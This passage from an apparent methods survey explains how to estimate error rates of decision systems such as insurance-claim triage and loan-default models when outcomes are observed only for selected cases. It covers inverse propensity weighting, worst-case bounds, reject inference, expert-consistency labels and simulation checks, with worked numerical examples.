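With a fixed threshold, every escalated claim has an observation probability of 1 and therefore a weight of 1. Inverse propensity weighting counts 4,000 errors in 100,000 claims and returns 4.0%. The estimate omits whatever the unreviewed claims contribute, so by the result of Sachdeva and colleagues its bias is

−P(accepted) × P(wrong | accepted) = −0.8 × 0.01 = −0.008

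or 0.8 percentage points too low. Sachdeva and colleagues stress that this is bias rather than variance, so clipping the weights cannot remove it. The usual warning sign is missing too. The variance formula for the lottery, applied to the reviewed claims, gives a standard error of exactly zero, because each of them was certain to be reviewed.

The size and direction of the bias depend on what the analyst counts. Weighting the wrong answers treats every accepted claim as right and gives 4,000 in 100,000, an error rate of 4%. Weighting the right answers treats every accepted claim as wrong and gives 16,000 in 100,000, an accuracy of 16% and therefore an error rate of 84%. Self-normalization assumes that accepted claims go wrong as often as escalated ones. It divides by the total weight of 20,000 and gives an error rate of 20%. With a working lottery, all three estimates would be close to 4.8%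 in a large enough sample.

Sachdeva and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained decision rules on support-deficient data, meaning data from a logging policy that never takes some of the actions. Shifting all rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 doesn't change which actions are better, but it made the rules trained by plain weighting perform much worse. Plain weighting counts the reward for an unsupported action as zero, which is the worst possible reward on the first scale and the best on the second.

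An analyst can easily detect the gap from the logged probabilities alone, without knowing the rule, as long as those probabilities are correct. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the share of the target policy's actions that lack support add up to 1. The insurer's weights average 0.2, so 80% of claims had no chance of review.

### Worst-case bounds

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target into the part the data identify and the part they don't. For the insurer, the identified part is the 4.0 percentage points from escalated claims. The accepted claims can add anything from 0 to 80 points, so the error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%, the same range as when the heavily weighted reviews were discarded. These limits are a form of Manski bounds. After a lottery, the insurer can narrow the range by restoring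 the discarded reviews, but a fixed threshold leaves no such reviews to restore.

The interval's width, 80 points, equals the share of claims that the system accepts. If the insurer came to rely on the system more and escalated only 5% of claims, the interval would widen to 95 points, and the insurer would know less about the system's error rate.

Bounds this wide can still settle some questions. If the insurer tolerates an error rate of at most 3%, the lower bound of 4% shows that the system exceeds that limit. But the same records could not show that the system meets any limit below the upper bound of 84%.

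Comparing two systems can be easier than estimating the error rate of either one. Suppose a new model gives the same answers as the old one on accepted claims but gets 18,000 of the escalated claims right instead of 16,000. Its error rate is 2 percentage points lower, whatever the true outcomes of the accepted claims. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this idea to decisions that affect two groups of people. It gives a test of whether an existing algorithm could be on the best attainable trade-off between accuracy and fairness under any possible values of the missing outcomes. If the algorithm fails the test, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those values are. The result applies only when accuracy is measured by classification error and fairness by equal shares of favourable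 decisions.

### Extrapolating past the threshold

Most analysts will want a single figure, which they can get from an outcome model. Suppose the insurer sorts its escalated claims by confidence and finds that the error rate falls in a straight line from 36% for the least confident claims to 4% at the threshold, with an average of 20%, as before. The analysts must then use the model to extrapolate this trend to the 80,000 claims above the threshold, which nobody has checked.

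| Assumed error rate past the threshold | Average among accepted claims | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling along the same line until it reaches zero | 0.06% | 4.05% |
| Stays at 4% | 4% | 7.2% |
| Rises again among the most confident claims | 10% | 12% |

All three curves fit the reviewed claims equally well, because they differ only where there are no reviews. The last row is quite possible, since a system may be confidently wrong about, for example, a new kind of forged invoice. In the running example the true average is 1%, which does not appear in any row of the table.

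Sachdeva and colleagues prove that when a model predicts the missing outcomes, the remaining bias equals the model's average error on the unsupported actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. If the insurer's model predicts 4% for accepted claims when the truth is 1%, the overall estimate is too high by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. The doubly robust estimator doesn't reduce this bias, because its correction term applies only to reviewed claims and it returns the model's prediction for accepted ones. When Sachdeva and colleagues weakened their outcome model by giving it fewer features, every method that relied on it performed substantially worse, including the doubly robust estimator.

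Their preferred remedy is to consider only decision rules that seldom take unsupported actions. That makes sense for a company choosing which advertisements to show, but it does not help the insurer, which wants to know about exactly the claims that lack support.

Extrapolation is justified if the analyst has the right functional form, but Khan and colleagues call this a "strong and unverifiable assumption". Evidence for it must come from outside the records, perhaps from an earlier trial in which reviewers checked every case. A weaker assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error rate can change, gives bounds instead of a single figure.

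### Cases just either side of the threshold

Claims just above the threshold are nearly identical to claims just below it. If the error rate changes smoothly with confidence, it must be about 4% on both sides. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, turn this intuition into a general method for logging policies that may be wholly or partly deterministic. Their central quantity is the approximate propensity score, the average probability that the policy takes an action within a small ball around x, as the ball shrinks to nothing:

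p*(x) = lim (δ → 0) of the average of p(x′) over all x′ within distance δ of x

The score for review is 1 for a claim well inside the escalated region and 0 for a claim well inside the accepted region. It is typically 1/2 for a claim on the boundary, because half of the ball around that claim lies on each side. If average outcomes are continuous, the data identify the average outcome of an action wherever its score is above zero, which for the insurer means in the escalated region and on the boundary. The method therefore adds only the 4% error rate at the threshold, which applies to almost none of the 80,000 accepted claims.

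To go further, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in average outcome between any two actions is the same for every case. In the insurer's problem, leaving a claim unreviewed always yields a recorded reward of zero, so a constant difference would mean that all claims have the same error rate. The method would then apply the 4% error rate at the threshold to every accepted claim and estimate the error rate as 4.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2%, as in the second row of the table. But the assumption is false for the reviewed claims, whose error rates range from 36% to 4%.

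The assumption is more plausible in the applications that Narita and colleagues have in mind, where each action has its own recorded outcome. Mercari, an online marketplace, offered a coupon to new customers whose predicted response was in the top 80%, and it recorded how much every customer spent, with or without a coupon. In a simple comparison, customers selected for the coupon spent less than the others. Among customers near the cut-off, the coupon raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the size of the ball, although the lowest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The analysis used between 2,758 and 9,602 of the 89,486 customers. Without the constant-difference assumption, these estimates apply only to customers at the cut-off, but Mercari could still use them to decide whether to lower it slightly.

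In a simulation in the same paper, under a deterministic logging policy, the method's bias was about 0.05, compared with 0.34 for an outcome model. However, the test favoured the method, because the simulated data satisfied the constant-difference assumption by design and the outcome model had the wrong functional form.

Palomba and colleagues apply the same idea, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, to systems that defer some cases to a human expert. If the analyst has the model's answers on every case and knows the truth for the deferred ones, she can compare human and model directly on those. When the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, the design identifies only the difference between human and model accuracy at the threshold, so it gives no overall error rate. If the human is more accurate there, that suggests deferring more cases, and if the model is,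 fewer.

The design also needs outcomes on both sides of the threshold, which the insurer lacks. It assumes continuity, which Palomba and colleagues say an analyst can disprove but never confirm. Continuity would fail if, for instance, the system ran an extra check before answering any claim below the threshold. Estimates that use only cases near a threshold also tend to be noisy. Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic and four real datasets, and many of the results on real data were not statistically significant. They suggest small test sets and small true differences near the threshold as possible reasons.

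### When the threshold has moved

A threshold that changes over time can partly substitute for random selection. Strehl and colleagues observe that a policy that always takes one action on Monday and another on Tuesday can be treated as choosing between them at random with equal probability, if both days have the same number of cases and the cases are alike. They prove that their estimator has the same expected value under a sequence of deterministic policies as under a single random policy that averages them.

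Suppose the insurer escalated the least confident 30% of claims until June and the least confident 20% afterwards. Over the year, 10,000 claims fall between the two thresholds, and each had a 50% chance of arriving while reviewers were still checking that band. If 300 of these claims are wrong, reviewers find about 150 errors, and each counts twice. The estimate rises from 4.0% to 4.3%. The worst-case bounds narrow to 4.3% and 74.3%, which are still 70 points apart because the remaining 70,000 claims never had a chance of review.

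A period of full review would close the gap. If reviewers checked every claim in January, when the system was new, each accepted claim would have a one-in-twelve chance of review. They would find about 67 of the 800 errors on accepted claims. Counting each of these twelve times would bring the estimate to about 4.8%.

The estimate then depends on whether January was like the rest of the year. A hailstorm in spring or a new kind of insurance in autumn would make the year's claims differ from January's. An update to the system would also be a problem, unless the insurer ran the new version on the January claims and compared its answers with the reviewers' findings. Strehl and colleagues also assume that the sequence of decision policies does not depend on the data used for the evaluation. Companies may well violate this assumption by relaxing a threshold because recent reviews found few errors.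 If those reviews found few errors partly by chance, the same chance result lowers the estimated error rate.

### Randomness that comes from users

A fixed system may serve unpredictable people. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, consider a website that always displays the same ranked list to the same kind of user. Weighting by the probability of each ranking fails here, because every ranking but one has a probability of zero. But users click on some items and not on others, so each item in the list has some probability of a click. The new estimator multiplies the earnings that follow a click on an item by

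P(user clicks the item under the new ranking) / P(user clicks the item under the old ranking)

In an example from the paper, the item at the bottom of the old list had a 20% chance of a click, and the new policy would raise this to 48%. Each purchase that followed a click on that item therefore has a weight of 48/20 = 2.4.

Tanaka and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two conditions. Every item that users might click under the new ranking must have some chance of a click under the old one, and what a user spends after clicking on an item must not depend on the other items in the list. The proof also assumes that the click probabilities are known, but in practice the analyst must estimate them from the log. In simulations with fully deterministic logging, the method had much lower error than existing weighting methods, even when spending depended somewhat on the other items.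 On data from a video app, with deterministic old and new rankings and simulated clicks, it also did better than those methods but had a noticeable bias, because some items had no chance of a click under the old ranking.

This method improves the evaluation of rankings, but it does not carry over to the insurer. An item that nobody clicks earns nothing, so the website has a complete record of what its old ranking earned. The insurer's record can miss errors, because a wrong answer on an accepted claim is an error even if nobody discovers it. To use the method, the insurer would need a chance event that reveals the truth about accepted claims. It would have to be able to estimate the event's probability, and among claims with the same record, the event would have to be unrelated to whether the system was right. Customer complaints are the obvious candidate, but they fail the last requirement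 because a customer whose claim the system wrongly refused has more reason to complain than one whose claim it rightly refused.

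## Filling in unseen outcomes under stated assumptions

Like customers who complain to an insurer, loan officers, judges and doctors often know things that the records omit, and their decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because of an evasive answer that isn't in the file. Refused applicants are then probably riskier than approved ones with the same record, so unconfoundedness fails and reweighting the approved loans cannot correct for the difference.

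Suppose a lender's officers grant 8,000 of 10,000 loan applications, and 400 of those loans (5%) default. The lender wants to test an AI model that flags applicants it predicts will default. Nobody knows whether the 2,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, so any estimate of the model's true error rate depends partly on an assumption about them.

### Reject inference in lending

Lenders often estimate outcomes for refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) contrasts it with the "known good-bad" approach, which treats the granted loans as if they were the whole population. Extrapolation, a common form of reject inference, predicts refused applicants' outcomes from a model of the granted loans. This again assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that refused applicants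 would default as often as accepted applicants with the same record.

Risk ratings of rejected applicants can be mistaken for evidence of how those applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard built from data on small Malaysian businesses approved for loans, then applied to 264 that were rejected. The scorecard put 256 of the 264 in the high-risk class and none in the low-risk class, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But none of the rejected businesses has a repayment record. The ratings show that these businesses resemble the riskier borrowers on recorded features, but the ratings would be the same whether a tenth or half of the businesses would have defaulted.

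*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) acknowledges that researchers cannot directly score a reject-inference method either. It uses a substitute measure called "kickout", which compares the applications a model accepts before and after reject inference. A method scores well if it removes many bad loans and few good ones. But a loan counts as good or bad only if its outcome is known, so kickout relies on applicants the lender had accepted.

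*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) reports gains from reject inference in synthetic data where outcomes were missing at random, a condition that fails when an officer uses private knowledge to select cases. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik found that the assumption behind reject inference held only under narrow conditions.

Some corrections drop the unconfoundedness assumption and let acceptance depend on the outcome. They require a shadow variable, which is a recorded feature that helps predict default but has no influence on acceptance once the outcome and the other features are fixed. If accepted applicants differ from all applicants on the shadow variable after adjusting for the other features, the difference must come from selection on the outcome, and its size shows how strong that selection was.

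Good shadow variables are hard to find. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a correction that Bücker helped publish in 2013 for a German bank with 9,780 applications, 4,000 accepted loans and 169 defaults. The original analysis used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it hardly predicted acceptance. Bücker now finds that it hardly predicted default either. Its chi-squared statistic was 0.33, against a conventional standard of 10, so the data could not identify the correction.

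None of the bank's 13 features would have worked as a shadow variable. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but it was also among the strongest predictors of acceptance. Bücker argues that this was inevitable, since a bank that wants to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them. A much larger dataset of 1.8 million applications from the lending platform Lending Club had no usable shadow variable either.

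Bücker also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of defaults that the model identifies, collapses. This can happen because defaults are rare. A model that predicted repayment for every loan would identify no defaults, yet it would be wrong about only 5% of the granted loans in the example.

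### Treating consistent experts as right

When experts agree so consistently that an outcome is never observed, an evaluator can use their shared decision in place of the missing outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the courts have no record of how they would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) first fits a model that predicts the experts' decisions.

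Fitting the model of the experts' decisions involves no missing data, because every case has a recorded decision. Where the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, the experts' decision serves as the true label. A second model is then trained on these labels and the observed outcomes.

The method neither solves nor worsens the problem of unrecorded information. If such information affects the experts' decisions, they will decide differently on cases with identical records. The first model then can't predict their decisions with near certainty, so it fills in no labels for those cases.

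Usually only one expert sees each case, and one expert, such as a night-shift worker, may handle most cases of a certain kind. A near-certain prediction may then reflect that person's habits. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* addresses this by calculating how each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more, and keeping only the predictions that don't depend heavily on a few experts.

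The data cannot show whether experts who agree are correct. The paper tests the consequences on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. When the experts judged some patients reliably and others badly, adding their consistent decisions raised the AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.86. When all of them turned away every woman, the AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.602.

The paper also uses 46,544 calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model with added labels was better at finding calls where investigators confirmed the allegation or offered the family services, and it remained good at predicting removal from the home. But the researchers could check this only on calls that workers had sent for investigation, so the results don't show whether the labels filled in for the other calls were correct.

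Another drawback of using this approach to measure error rates is that a system counts as wrong on the filled-in cases whenever it disagrees with the experts. Avoiding a mistake that all the experts made would therefore raise the system's measured error rate.

### Borrowing a related outcome

A proxy outcome is a related event that is recorded for everyone. A lender may be able to see whether each applicant, whether granted a loan or refused one, defaulted on a credit card. Card defaults and loan defaults often differ. Rather than treat them as the same, Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among granted ones with the same record.

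Suppose card and loan outcomes agree for 92% of granted applicants, and 4% of refused applicants default on a card. If we assume the same rate of agreement among the refused, the two outcomes would disagree for 8% of them. The refused applicants' loan default rate is highest if everyone who defaulted on a card would also default on the loan. The 8% would then all be people who default only on the loan, for a total of 12%. The rate is lowest if none of the card defaulters would default on the loan. They would make up half of the 8%, leaving 4% who default only on the loan. The loan default rate among refused applicants is therefore between 4% and 12%.

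The 92% agreement may be little better than chance. If 5% of granted applicants default on the loan and 4% on a card, the outcomes would agree 91.4% of the time even if they were unrelated. The assumption of equal agreement may also be false, because people refused a loan may borrow on their cards instead, so a card default may not mean the same thing for them.

### Bounding the gap

Rambachan and colleagues treat all these approaches as ways of limiting one unknown quantity. Let μ₁(x) be the default rate among granted applicants with record x, and let π₀(x) be the share of applicants with that record whom the lender refused. Let δ(x) be the gap, which is the default rate among the refused minus the rate among the granted. The risk for all applicants with record x is then

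(1 − π₀(x)) × μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × (μ₁(x) + δ(x)) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x)

The records supply everything except δ(x), for which the analyst states a lowest and a highest value. Setting both to zero assumes unconfoundedness, and allowing every possible value of δ(x) gives the worst-case bounds.

In the example, the lender grants 80% of applications and 5% of those loans default. Suppose it refuses the same share of every kind of applicant, and refused applicants are between 0 and 10 percentage points riskier than granted ones with the same record. The overall default rate is then between 5% + 0.2 × 0% = 5% and 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 7%. The worst-case bounds are 4% and 24%.

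The model's error rate requires one more step, because extra defaults among the refused make some of its answers wrong and others right. Suppose there are just two kinds of record, one that the model flags and one that it does not:

| | Granted | Defaults among granted | Refused | Possible defaults among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 to 60 |
| Not flagged | 7,200 | 240 (3.3%) | 1,800 | 60 to 240 |
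| Total | 8,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 100 to 300 |

The model is wrong about flagged applicants who repay and unflagged ones who default. Among granted applicants, that makes 640 + 240 = 880 errors, or 11%. Among refused applicants, the model makes the fewest errors if 60 flagged and 60 unflagged applicants would default, which gives 140 + 60 = 200 errors. It makes the most if 40 flagged and 240 unflagged applicants would default, which gives 160 + 240 = 400 errors. The true error rate is therefore between 10.8% and 12.8%. With no limit on the gap, it could be anywhere from 8.8% to 28.8%.

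An analyst can also limit the gap as a ratio, for instance by assuming that refused applicants are at most twice as likely to default as granted ones with the same record. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits the ratio of the odds instead. The two limits are similar for rare outcomes. If 5% of granted applicants default, a ratio of 2 allows up to 10% among the refused and an odds ratio of 2 allows up to 9.5%. If 60% default, a ratio of 2 would allow 120%, so it imposes no limit, while an odds ratio of 2 allows up to 75%.

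The choice between ratio and odds limits also affects estimation. With ratio limits, Rambachan and colleagues can use cross-fitting and a doubly robust correction, so the remaining bias in the bounds on overall performance depends on the product of the two fitted models' errors. Mansouri shows that with odds limits, a squared error from the outcome model also remains, so that model's accuracy matters even when the analyst knows the observation probabilities.

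### True and false positive rates

The true positive rate is the share of all defaults that the model flags. Here the number of defaults is itself unknown, so the gap affects both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If a flagged and b unflagged refused applicants would default, the rate is

(160 + a) / (400 + a + b), with a between 40 and 60 and b between 60 and 240

An analyst who bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets 200 to 220 for the numerator and 500 to 700 for the denominator, which gives a rate between 28.6% and 44%. Neither end is possible. The upper end, for instance, assumes 60 defaults among flagged refused applicants in the numerator but only 40 in the denominator. If a and b have the same values in both, the rate is between 200/680 = 29.4% and 220/520 = 42.3%.

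With thousands of kinds of record, the analyst has to choose all the gaps together. This is a linear-fractional program, which Rambachan and colleagues convert into an ordinary linear program that standard software can solve. The false positive rate, the share of would-be repayers whom the model flags, is calculated the same way. In the example it is between 8.2% and 8.6%, a narrow range because most applicants repay under any allowed gap.

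### Breakdown values and an Australian bank

An analyst who is reluctant to choose a gap can instead calculate the breakdown value, which is how large the gap would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the lender requires an error rate of at most 12%, or 1,200 errors. If the gap can be anything from zero to g, the model makes at most 1,100 + 1,800 × g errors, which reaches 1,200 when g is 5.6 percentage points. The model meets the requirement as long as refused applicants are no more than 5.6 points riskier than granted ones with the same record.

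Rambachan and colleagues apply these methods to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third were funded, meaning the bank approved the loan and the applicant accepted it. Of the funded loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months. They built a simple credit score from funded loans in one part of the data and evaluated it on the rest. They assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same record.

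The main measure is mean square error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). It was 0.143 under unconfoundedness (Γ = 1) and between 0.138 and 0.182 with Γ = 2. The AUROC was 0.637 under unconfoundedness and between 0.575 and 0.705 with Γ = 1.5.

The researchers then compared income groups and found that, under unconfoundedness, the score's mean square error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The score remained less accurate for the poorer group as long as unfunded applicants were less than 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones (the breakdown value). The AUROC was almost the same for both groups under unconfoundedness (0.616 and 0.603), and with Γ = 1.25 the two ranges overlapped almost completely.

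These figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of a working credit score. Predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give a mean square error of about 0.02 among the funded loans. Either the score's predictions were far above actual default rates or the evaluation data contained a larger share of defaults. The lower limit on the gap is also debatable. Some unfunded applicants had turned the bank down, perhaps for a better offer elsewhere, and may have been safer than those who accepted. The assumption allows for some such applicants, but it rules out unfunded applicants being safer on average than funded ones with the same record.

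### Records with no observed cases

The method still assumes overlap, because it measures the gap relative to the default rate among granted applicants with the same record. Mansouri also assumes overlap.

The insurer with a fixed confidence threshold cannot meet this requirement, so it would have to compare accepted claims with a different group. If the insurer assumed that accepted claims are wrong no more often than claims at the threshold, where the rate was 4%, the true error rate would be between 4.0% and 7.2%. This range contains the true rate of 4.8%, but only because confident mistakes are rare in this example.

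### Accuracy and fairness together

A lender may want its decision rule to be accurate for each of two groups and to treat the groups alike. A rule is on the accuracy-fairness frontier if no other rule does better on one of these counts without doing worse on another. Coston and colleagues developed a way to find the fairest model among those about as accurate as an existing one, but they assumed unconfoundedness, meaning that selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features have the same outcomes on average. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* tests whether an existing rule could be on the frontier, and its test requires neither unconfoundedness nor a limit on how much outcomes differ between selected and unselected cases.

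The test assumes that every missing outcome agrees with the existing rule's decision, which is the assumption most favorable to that rule. Suppose the rule would refuse 100 applicants with a certain record. Officers had granted loans to 60 of them, and 55 of those repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, refusing all 100 makes 55 errors and granting all 100 makes 45. Granting therefore makes at least 10 fewer errors, whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper builds a replacement rule from such changes and proves that no other rule at least as fair can guarantee both groups a larger gain in accuracy.

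In this simple case, the argument works only because known errors make up more than half of the 100 applicants. If 45 had repaid instead of 55, it would have shown nothing. The general result also requires every kind of record to include some observed cases with each outcome, so it still needs overlap. The paper's results cover any measures of accuracy and fairness under unconfoundedness and overlap. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

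### Who chooses the gap

One objection to bounding the gap is that the analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the limit. If refused applicants could be 20 points riskier instead of 10, the upper bound on the lender's error rate would rise from 12.8% to 14.6%. The analyst cannot determine from the repayment records which limit is right, and Mansouri describes the limit as a declared scenario.

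The usual reply is that a single figure depends on the same judgment but leaves it unstated. The lender's 11% is correct if the gap is exactly zero, which would mean that its officers' private impressions don't help predict who will repay. The lender presumably believes they do help, since it pays officers to interview applicants. Reporting 11% alone therefore requires a stronger and less plausible assumption than reporting 10.8% to 12.8%.

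This is a good argument against the single figure, but it does not show that any particular range is wide enough. In the heart disease simulation by Schubert and colleagues, among patients with the least worrying ECGs, the odds of hidden disease were about 28 times as high in tested patients as in untested ones. An analyst who assumed that these odds differed by at most a factor of 2 would have reported a cautious-looking range that excluded the true value. Analysts therefore need outside evidence for the limit, perhaps from lenders that accept some applicants at random or from officers of differing strictness. They should also set the limit before they see the results. Reporting a breakdown value avoids having to choose a limit, but readers still have to judge whether a gap of that size is likely.

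Where hidden outcomes can still be discovered, an organisation can also pay to recover some of them. Mansouri derives a rule for choosing which ones, favouring cases where the outcome is most uncertain and would most change the measured loss, relative to the cost of checking. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about the model's largest errors. Recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

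## Simulations that check estimates against known answers

The experiments with hidden loan repayments follow a common design. Researchers start with cases whose outcomes they know, or generate the outcomes themselves, then hide some of them by a chosen rule and check whether an estimator recovers the right answer from the rest. Because they know the hidden outcomes, they can calculate the estimate's bias, which an insurer cannot do for its own estimate.

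### Five ways of hiding outcomes

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, gave an early demonstration in medicine. They generated 10,000 cases and used a model that knew the exact probability of the outcome for each one. Even this model is wrong on 25% of cases, because the outcome is partly random. Its AUROC (its chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) is 0.84. They then hid outcomes in five ways:

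| Outcomes observed | Error rate | AUROC | Share of positive predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 0.84 | 75% |
| A random half | 25% | 0.84 | 75% |
| Mostly hard cases (predicted risk near 50%) | 37% | 0.68 | 63% |
| Mostly easy cases (predicted risk near 0% or 100%) | 15% | 0.91 | 85% |
| Every negative case, half the positive ones | 25% | 0.84 | 61% |
| Every positive case, half the negative ones | 25% | 0.84 | 86% |

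When selection depends on features, the observed cases contain the wrong mix of easy and hard ones, but they are still representative at any given level of predicted risk. Among cases with a predicted risk of 90%, 90% turn out positive, whether the sample contains many of them or few. A calibration plot, which compares predicted with actual risk at each level, therefore stays accurate. The error rate and the AUROC change with the mix because they average over all levels. The insurer's escalation rule has the same effect.

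Selection on the outcome has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose half of the positive cases disappear at random. The remaining positive cases have the same distribution of scores as before, so a random positive case still outranks a random negative one 84% of the time. But positive cases now make up a third of the sample instead of half, so a positive prediction is right less often. A perfectly calibrated model also appears to overestimate risk, because only a third of the observed cases with a predicted risk of 50% are positive.

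The error rate stays at 25% in the last two rows only because this model is wrong equally often on positive and negative cases. If the model had missed 10% of positive cases and wrongly flagged 30% of negative ones, the true error rate would be 20%, and losing half of the positive cases would raise the observed rate to about 23%. When doctors select patients partly on unrecorded information, selection depends on both features and outcomes, and an analyst can't trust the calibration plot or the AUROC.

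Inverse propensity weighting recovered the true value of every measure on average, but the estimates were less precise. When mostly hard cases were observed, the weighted AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 across repeated simulations, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 when all outcomes were available. When selection depended on the outcome, the correction also required knowing that exactly half of the positive cases were missing, which a real analyst could not learn from the records.

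### Withholding alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues then studied a hospital tool that causes some of the outcomes it predicts to go unrecorded. They trained three models on Stanford patient records to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, one each for hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), troponin I (a marker of heart damage) and sodium. When a doctor orders a test with a highly predictable result, an alert suggests cancelling it. If the doctor agrees, the test isn't run and nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

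The tests that still go ahead are mostly those with uncertain results, so the model appears to get worse as soon as it goes into use. In simulations that deployed each model on 10,000 test orders from 2020, the AUROC among observed results was up to 20% below the actual AUROC. The researchers warn that a hospital might scrap a successful tool because of this apparent decline.

Their remedy is to have the software withhold a random 5% of alerts. When an alert is withheld, the doctor orders the test as intended and its result counts 20 times, while results from tests that never triggered an alert count once. The weighted AUROC, averaged over 1,000 simulations at each setting, matched the actual AUROC at every alert threshold tested. This works like the insurer's lottery but costs less, because the doctor had already decided to order the test.

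The researchers treat a test result as missing if the doctor ignored an alert and ordered the test anyway. A hospital could instead estimate how often doctors do this and weight the results accordingly, but a doctor probably has a reason for overriding the alert, and the record may not contain it. Excluding these results leaves only the random number and the model's own score to determine which results count.

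As with the insurer's rare reviews, withholding fewer alerts makes the weighted estimate noisier. The unweighted estimate improves again when nearly every order triggers an alert, because nearly all the recorded results then come from randomly withheld alerts, which are close to a random sample of all orders.

### Estimating errors at a different hospital

A hospital may also want to know how a model will perform on patients unlike those in its records. Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator for this problem on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They kept the patients' real ages, weights and other features but simulated the outcomes, giving older patients a higher risk.

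One simulation used a model trained at a hospital with fairly typical patients, where about 70% of the outcomes were hidden. The aim was to estimate the model's average error at three other hospitals, where every outcome was hidden. One had younger patients and more African Americans, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients. The simulation was run 20 times in each of eight settings, with selection favouring younger patients more strongly from one setting to the next.

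The estimator that corrected for both selection and the change of hospital was the least biased at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for selection was nearly unbiased only at the hospital whose patients were like those in the records. A method that corrected only for the change of hospital was biased at every hospital, and its bias increased as selection grew stronger. Multiplying the two sets of weights without an outcome model also gave substantial bias.

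The combined estimator's lead was smaller on root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and random variation. The method that corrected only for the change of hospital did about as well as the combined estimator where patients were younger, and the method that corrected only for selection did about as well where more patients were white. At the hospital with older patients, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. The selection was also fairly mild. By the formula in the paper's appendix, at the strongest setting, patients in their eighties had roughly a 25% chance of an observed outcome, compared with about 31% for patients under 80.

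In separate simulations, Ulichney and Coston violated their assumptions one at a time. When a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it, every method became increasingly biased. When they hid all outcomes in one extreme region of the original population, which violates overlap, the combined estimator stayed unbiased, probably because the new population contained few cases from that region. The insurer's situation is different because unreviewed claims make up 80% of its business.

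### Estimates checked against live results

An off-policy estimate uses data collected under one policy to predict how another would perform. Companies can test the estimate by running both policies at once and comparing it with the second policy's actual results. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides public data for such tests. The earlier Criteo advertising log came from a single policy, so it could not be used this way.

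The data come from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each display of recommendations to one of two policies. One chose items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which favours items that seem likely to attract clicks but still tries the rest. Saito and colleagues used the Thompson sampling log to estimate the click rate of the random policy. The table gives the typical error of each estimator in percentage points:

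| | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Men's items, 10,000 records | Men's items, 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.079 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust, damped weights | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.373 | 0.046 |
| Actual click rate (%) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

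With 300,000 records, the doubly robust estimator with damped weights was the most accurate for all items, men's items and women's items. With 10,000, the direct method, which relies entirely on an outcome model, was best for men's and women's items. Even the best estimator for men's items was typically off by 0.30 percentage points on a rate of 0.51%. For all items, the direct method did no better with 300,000 records than with 10,000, which suggests that most of its error was bias.

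Few public datasets allow this kind of test. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that those available also have a fixed set of policies and sample sizes, so it uses simulation for more variety.

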